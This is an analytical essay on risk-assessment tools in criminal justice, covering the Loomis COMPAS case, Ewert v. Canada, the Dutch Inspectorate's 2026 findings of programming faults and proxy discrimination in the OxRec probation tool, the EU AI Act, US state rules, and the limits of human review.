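In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial instrument with a secret formula, which rated him high on all three risk scales. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

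Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept the formula a trade secret. The score described a group, but he was entitled to an individualized sentence. COMPAS also considered sex, and he said a judge may not hold being male against a defendant.

The court rejected every argument. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the answers behind them, because they came from public records or from him. Checking the answers lets a defendant confirm that his file lists the right number of arrests, but it doesn't show him how much each arrest counts or whether the software calculated the score correctly. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described in 2017 how Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS questionnaire after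 a parole board denied him parole. Because the weights were secret, he could not show how much the mistake mattered.

The court accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, so an instrument that ignored sex would misjudge both. In the Broward County data, women were arrested again less often than men with similar scores, which supports the factual part of this reasoning. But accuracy alone cannot justify using sex, since the same reasoning could justify using race wherever race improved a prediction. Loomis had not made the separate constitutional claim that the use of sex denied him equal protection of the law, so the court did not have to decide it.

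The ruling limits how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. The first two limits are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who finds that a defendant cannot live safely in the community has largely decided on prison. The third is easy to meet. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but Green and Chen's participants did not notice that a score had changed how they decided.

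Any Wisconsin presentence report with COMPAS scores must now carry written warnings to the judge that the company keeps the weights secret, that no study had tested the instrument on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority defendants disproportionately high. The report must also include warnings that such tools need regular retesting and that the developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

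An unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that these warnings would do little because they do not tell judges how serious the criticisms are, most judges have no means of finding out, and judges face pressure to use the tools. This seems right, since a judge who reads that a score may be too high for minority defendants still does not know how many points, if any, to subtract for a particular defendant. Nobody appears to have tested the Wisconsin warnings on judges, but when Zottola and colleagues varied the wording of risk information, pretrial staff made much the same recommendations.

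### Ewert v. Canada

Loomis had to show that COMPAS had treated him unfairly, although he had no access to the evidence he needed. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put part of that burden on the government.

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that Canada's federal prison service used to assess prisoners' psychopathy and risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. By statute, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven votes to two, that the service had broken this duty, because it had known since 2000 of the concern that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners and had kept using them without checking.

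Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had not proved that the tools predicted worse for Indigenous people. He won only on the issue where the prison service had to show that it had checked the tools. This division of the burden is sensible because a prisoner doesn't have the thousands of records that a prison service can test. Checks can also reveal problems that no individual defendant could discover, such as the failure of the PSA's missed-court scale for Native American defendants in Pennington County.

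The ruling concerned prison decisions, such as a prisoner's security level and preparation for parole, and it interpreted a statute that binds only the prison service. A Canadian sentencing judge does not have the same duty to check a risk tool. Inspectors in the Netherlands have recently asked much the same question about a Dutch tool closely related to the Static-99, one of the five tools.

### The faults in OxRec

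Dutch probation officers write reports advising prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people, including what conditions might keep them from reoffending. Since 2018 they had filled in the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec) for every report. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the tool's source code, training material and use between January and October 2025. It published the results in February 2026 as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026).

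OxRec has thirteen questions, including ones about age, sex, criminal record, income, neighbourhood, and alcohol and drug misuse. It gives the chance of any new offence and of a new violent offence within one year and two years. For any offence, a chance below 30 percent counts as low risk, 30 to 50 percent as medium, and above 50 percent as high. For a violent offence, the boundaries are 10 and 30 percent. According to the probation service's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the results appear in an appendix to the advisory report, which goes to the defendant, the prosecutor and the judge.

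The Inspectorate found three faults in the probation service's software, all present since 2018:

1. Programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for everyone else. The tool therefore underestimated prisoners' risk and overestimated other people's.
2. The software treated anyone imprisoned for less than six months as someone who had not been in prison. Because of the swap, these people ended up with the right formula after all.
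3. For the risk of any new offence, drug misuse had a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571, which made drug users look slightly safer than they should.

The service had also left out two of the original questions. It dropped migration background to avoid discrimination, but gave every person 30.75 percent of the weight that a migrant would have received, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners used to build the tool. It had no data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software scored everyone as if they had none. The service never recalculated the other weights without these questions, which is the usual way to remove them.

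The original weights came from 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch adopted the tool, the developers tested it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated their risk. They lowered everyone's predictions by a constant factor, which can correct the average prediction without improving how the tool ranks people. The AUC was 0.68 in the Netherlands, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. Eleven of the thirteen questions also had different definitions in the two countries. In the Swedish data, having a job meant paid work, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for one's children.

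### How 21 percent and 1 percent can both be right

To measure the effect of these problems, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It then calculated the score for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did.

| | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Right risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
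| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Risk underestimated | 75% of combinations, by 4.9 points on average | 58% of combinations, by 1 point on average |
| Risk overestimated, average error | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), described this as a wrong assessment of risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". That wording is too loose, because the figure is 21 percent and is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of the roughly 43,500 assessments that officers completed each year in 2023 and 2024.

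Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, said in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the faults arose when others built the tool into the local software, without the developers' involvement. Fazel's team found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent using simulated data for 100,000 people, and argued that the Inspectorate had overstated the effect.

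Both figures could be correct, partly because the grid gives a rare combination of answers the same weight as a common one. To measure the effect of leaving out severe mental illness, the Inspectorate presumably had to include each combination once with it and once without, so half the combinations would include such an illness. Fazel puts the share in comparable groups at no more than 3 percent. A simulation that resembled real defendants would contain far fewer of these errors.

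The figures also measure different things. A small error can change the category of a person near a boundary, so someone whose risk should be 31 percent but is scored at 29 drops from medium to low. If 21 people out of 100 have a 5-point error that moves them across a boundary and the other 79 have no error, the average error is just over 1 point, but about a fifth of the group has the wrong label.

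Even so, the two results are hard to reconcile for the risk of any new offence. In the Inspectorate's grid, that error averaged about 5 points, ignoring direction. When overestimates and underestimates are allowed to offset each other, the estimates are still about 2 points too low on average. For violence, the error averaged 0.9 points, ignoring direction, which is close to Fazel's figure. Fazel's 1 percent is therefore plausible if it describes violent offences, or if real caseloads contain few of the combinations with the largest errors. The figure does not show that the category was right for nearly everyone.

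The grid may also be misleading about the direction of the errors. News reports stressed that OxRec made people look too safe, based on the underestimates in three-quarters of the grid. But OxRec sorts time in prison into four lengths, and three of them are six months or more. If the grid gave the four lengths equal weight, three-quarters of it would consist of people with at least six months in prison, whose estimated risk the swap lowered. Real probation reports often concern suspects who are not in prison, and the swap raised their estimated risk. Many of the people harmed may have been suspects who looked more dangerous than they would have under the correct formula.

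The service could probably find out how many people actually received the wrong category, apart from those affected by the missing question on mental illness. The Inspectorate notes that the answers collected since 2018 could have been used to retrain the tool, so the service could also run them through the correct formulas.

### Neighbourhood and income

The dispute over discrimination in OxRec began in 2020, when the legal scholar Gijs van Dijck published an evaluation of the tool. According to Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, Van Dijck argued that nobody knew whether ethnic profiling was happening, and that the courts should stop using the tool until someone did. A person's neighbourhood can reveal a good deal about their ethnic background where some districts have many residents from migrant families.

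The minister answered that the neighbourhood score measured social and economic position, not ethnicity. This does not address the objection that social and economic position is correlated with ethnicity. The probation service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 percent on average.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both neighbourhood and income likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* argues that the neighbourhood score can hardly be necessary if, as the service replied, it has little effect. Nobody had tested the tool without the questions about neighbourhood and income, and the Inspectorate concluded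 that using them this way was prohibited.

In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange with a member of parliament, the state secretary for justice said that the probation service would remove questions only if they led to an unjustified distinction. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that Jessica Westerik, the director of one of the probation organisations, defended the earlier decision. She said that the service had taken the 2020 warning very seriously, but that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to regard neighbourhood and income as relevant.

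Whether a factor predicts reoffending is a weaker test than whether it is fair to use. A person's neighbourhood may well predict new convictions, partly because police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, but it may still be an unfair reason to advise a harsher sentence. The inspection did not measure whether people from migrant families received higher scores than others with the same later record, and this basic audit was still missing after the tool had been in use for eight years.

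### The pause

In July 2025, the Inspectorate told the boards of the three probation organisations about its first findings. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. At the usual rate, officers would have completed about 25,000 assessments in those seven months, some with the swap still in place. The state secretary, asked why the service had not stopped sooner, said in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) that officers first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of their advice.

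The justice ministry set out those arrangements in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). Officers continue to judge the risk of reoffending from a structured questionnaire, and a colleague reviews the result. The service plans to bring OxRec back once it has fully checked the software and made the improvements. The ministry promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. In February the service listed the tool as "in development" in the Algorithm Register and said researchers were repeating the Dutch validation.

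The three instruments for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences remain in use. The Inspectorate found no programming faults in them, but it also found no Dutch tests of two of them, the STABLE-2007 and the ACUTE-2007. The only Dutch test of the third, the STATIC-99R (the revised version of the tool that Ewert challenged), used data on people from 1995 to 2002. Under the reasoning in *Ewert*, an agency in that position would have to start checking the tools.

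No one knows whether OxRec's faults changed a sentence. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention its results, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, and a mention does not show that the score affected the outcome. Westerik told the programme Nieuwsuur that she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences, though DutchNews.nl quotes her as calling the likelihood "very low". The member of parliament Coenradie asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably received a harsher punishment because of an algorithm, and the state secretary answered no. This answer is weak reassurance, because the ministry also says that nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have advised with the right score.

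### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, bans the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

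Under the Act, tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending are high-risk if they are not banned. So are tools that help a judge research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act allows these tools only if they have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. The people who oversee them must be able to understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard their output.

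These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as criminal justice, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Public bodies have longer for systems they already use. The Inspectorate gives the date for OxRec as 2 August 2030, when the tool will have been in the Dutch system for twelve years.

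The Inspectorate observes that OxRec looks like a banned system because it predicts crime by profiling. The ban does not apply to it because an officer, who also considers other information, makes the final assessment. The tool's legality therefore depends on the officer's contribution, and the Inspectorate had doubts about how meaningful that contribution was.

### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

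These rules apply only if OxRec is an AI system. The probation service said it was not, because it does not keep learning while in use. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) reject that argument. Under the Act, an AI system *may* adapt after its release but does not have to, and most machine learning systems in use today do not.

It is harder to decide whether OxRec can infer, which every AI system must be able to do under the Act. Its weights come from Cox regression, a statistical method published in 1972 that doctors use to estimate how long patients will survive. The Inspectorate reasoned that this was machine learning because the method derived the link between people's characteristics and reoffending from records with known outcomes.

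Bijlsma and colleagues point out that the distinction between Cox regression and machine learning does not hold up well. In Cox regression, a person decides which facts go in and how they combine, and the computer works out only the weights, whereas a neural network can learn from the data that young defendants with many convictions form a separate group. But naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also estimates only weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. What a method is called depends partly on who uses it and why, and OxRec's purpose is to predict.

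The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, favour a broad reading. That reading would cover ordinary statistics from education, lending and medicine, while a narrow one would exclude a score that can affect a person's liberty, in a field that the Act lists as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between the two readings and expect the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question.

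They are more critical of the Inspectorate's view that the STATIC-99R and the two related instruments are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. The exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for software that sorts or filters a database, and these instruments also grew out of statistical research. The PSA is hard to classify because its weights came from regression, like OxRec's, but its developers converted them into whole points, like the STATIC-99R's. A tool that staff complete on paper would fall outside the Act because it does not run on a machine.

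A law aimed at the harm would treat Lee's score the same whether a clerk or a computer added it up. Much of what went wrong with OxRec did not depend on the definition. The service lacked a privacy assessment that data protection law already required, and the ban on discrimination applies to paper forms as well as neural networks.

### State laws in America

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the rules for bail and sentencing come mostly from the states. Illinois, which abolished cash bail in 2023, forbids judges to deny release on the basis of a risk assessment alone. The defence must receive the scoring system and may challenge the tool's validity. Virginia passed a broader law in 2025 that requires a person to make every decision about detention before trial, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. Defendants may object to an AI tool's recommendation in any way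 the law already permits, which confirms their existing rights but adds none. It is debatable whether Virginia's own sentencing worksheet, a one-page points sheet, is an AI tool.

Judges can easily obey a ban on relying on the score alone, because every bail file also contains a charge and usually a criminal record. A judge who adopts the recommendation can truthfully say that other facts supported it. The ban would stop courts from releasing or detaining people automatically, but American courts mostly do not do that.

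Some states have chosen rules that affect the decision more. Texas magistrates must consult a report on the defendant's record before setting bail, but a 2021 law bars that report from including a risk score or a recommendation. In New Jersey, by contrast, a judge who departs from the recommendation has to explain why, so agreeing with it takes less work than overriding it, as in Kentucky.

A 2019 Idaho law requires the records used to build and validate a pretrial tool to be open to public inspection. It also lets defendants see the calculation behind their own scores and prevents companies from using trade secrecy to withhold this information. Such a law would have let Loomis test his first argument. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court ruled that a defendant was entitled to see the full assessment that had influenced the conditions of his probation.

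A serious challenge to a risk score requires an open formula, but the OxRec case shows that publishing the formula is not enough. The original model and its weights had been public since 2016, and the formula for the Dutch version since 2019. A lawyer who put a client's details into the published formula might have noticed that the percentage in the report was wrong, yet the fault remained until inspectors read the code. Few defence lawyers have the time or training to do this check, and they have no reason to suspect that a printed percentage results from a programming error. A court could make the check routine by requiring the report to show each answer, its weight and the sum, as the PSA's published points already allow.

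### Whether a human decision protects defendants

The judge in Loomis's case had the final say, as Dutch judges do. The AI Act and the American statutes rely on the same safeguard. The probation service says in the Algorithm Register that there is "always meaningful human intervention" when officers use OxRec.

There is some evidence for that. Officers had to give reasons for their own assessment, and some told the Inspectorate that they could depart from the tool. Their judgement matched its result in 78 percent of cases and differed in the rest. As with New York's judges, though, the matching cases do not show how much the score influenced the officers.

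Other evidence raises the concern that OxRec may have influenced officers' own judgement. The software showed its result just before asking for the officer's conclusion, which encourages officers to anchor on it. Some of the five officers interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, that it gave them less to think through, and that it could settle a doubtful case. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin. That undersells officers who have a full file and an interview, since lay people in the Broward County experiment predicted as well as COMPAS from a few lines of text.

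The same podcast discussed an officer who considers someone medium risk when OxRec rates them low. The officer could check whether the percentage was only a point or two short of medium and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. The software's average error for any new offence was about five points in the Inspectorate's grid, so staff were learning to treat differences smaller than the average error as meaningful.

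If officers worked at the 2023–2024 rate, they completed about 300,000 assessments before the service corrected the swap, and their review did not expose it. Careful officers missed it because swapped formulas still produce believable percentages, each officer sees one case at a time, and officers often never learn who reoffended. A person can correct a score for something unusual about the defendant. For instance, an officer who knew that OxRec ignored psychosis could have raised the estimate for a psychotic man, but the training did not explain the tool well enough for that. But finding a fault that affects everybody requires running test cases through the software and comparing the results with the published formula.

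The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security says it cannot determine whether the faults changed any advice, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that nobody can now reconstruct. The service could have avoided this problem by having officers record their own estimate before they saw OxRec's. It would then know how often they changed their estimates, in which direction, and for which defendants.
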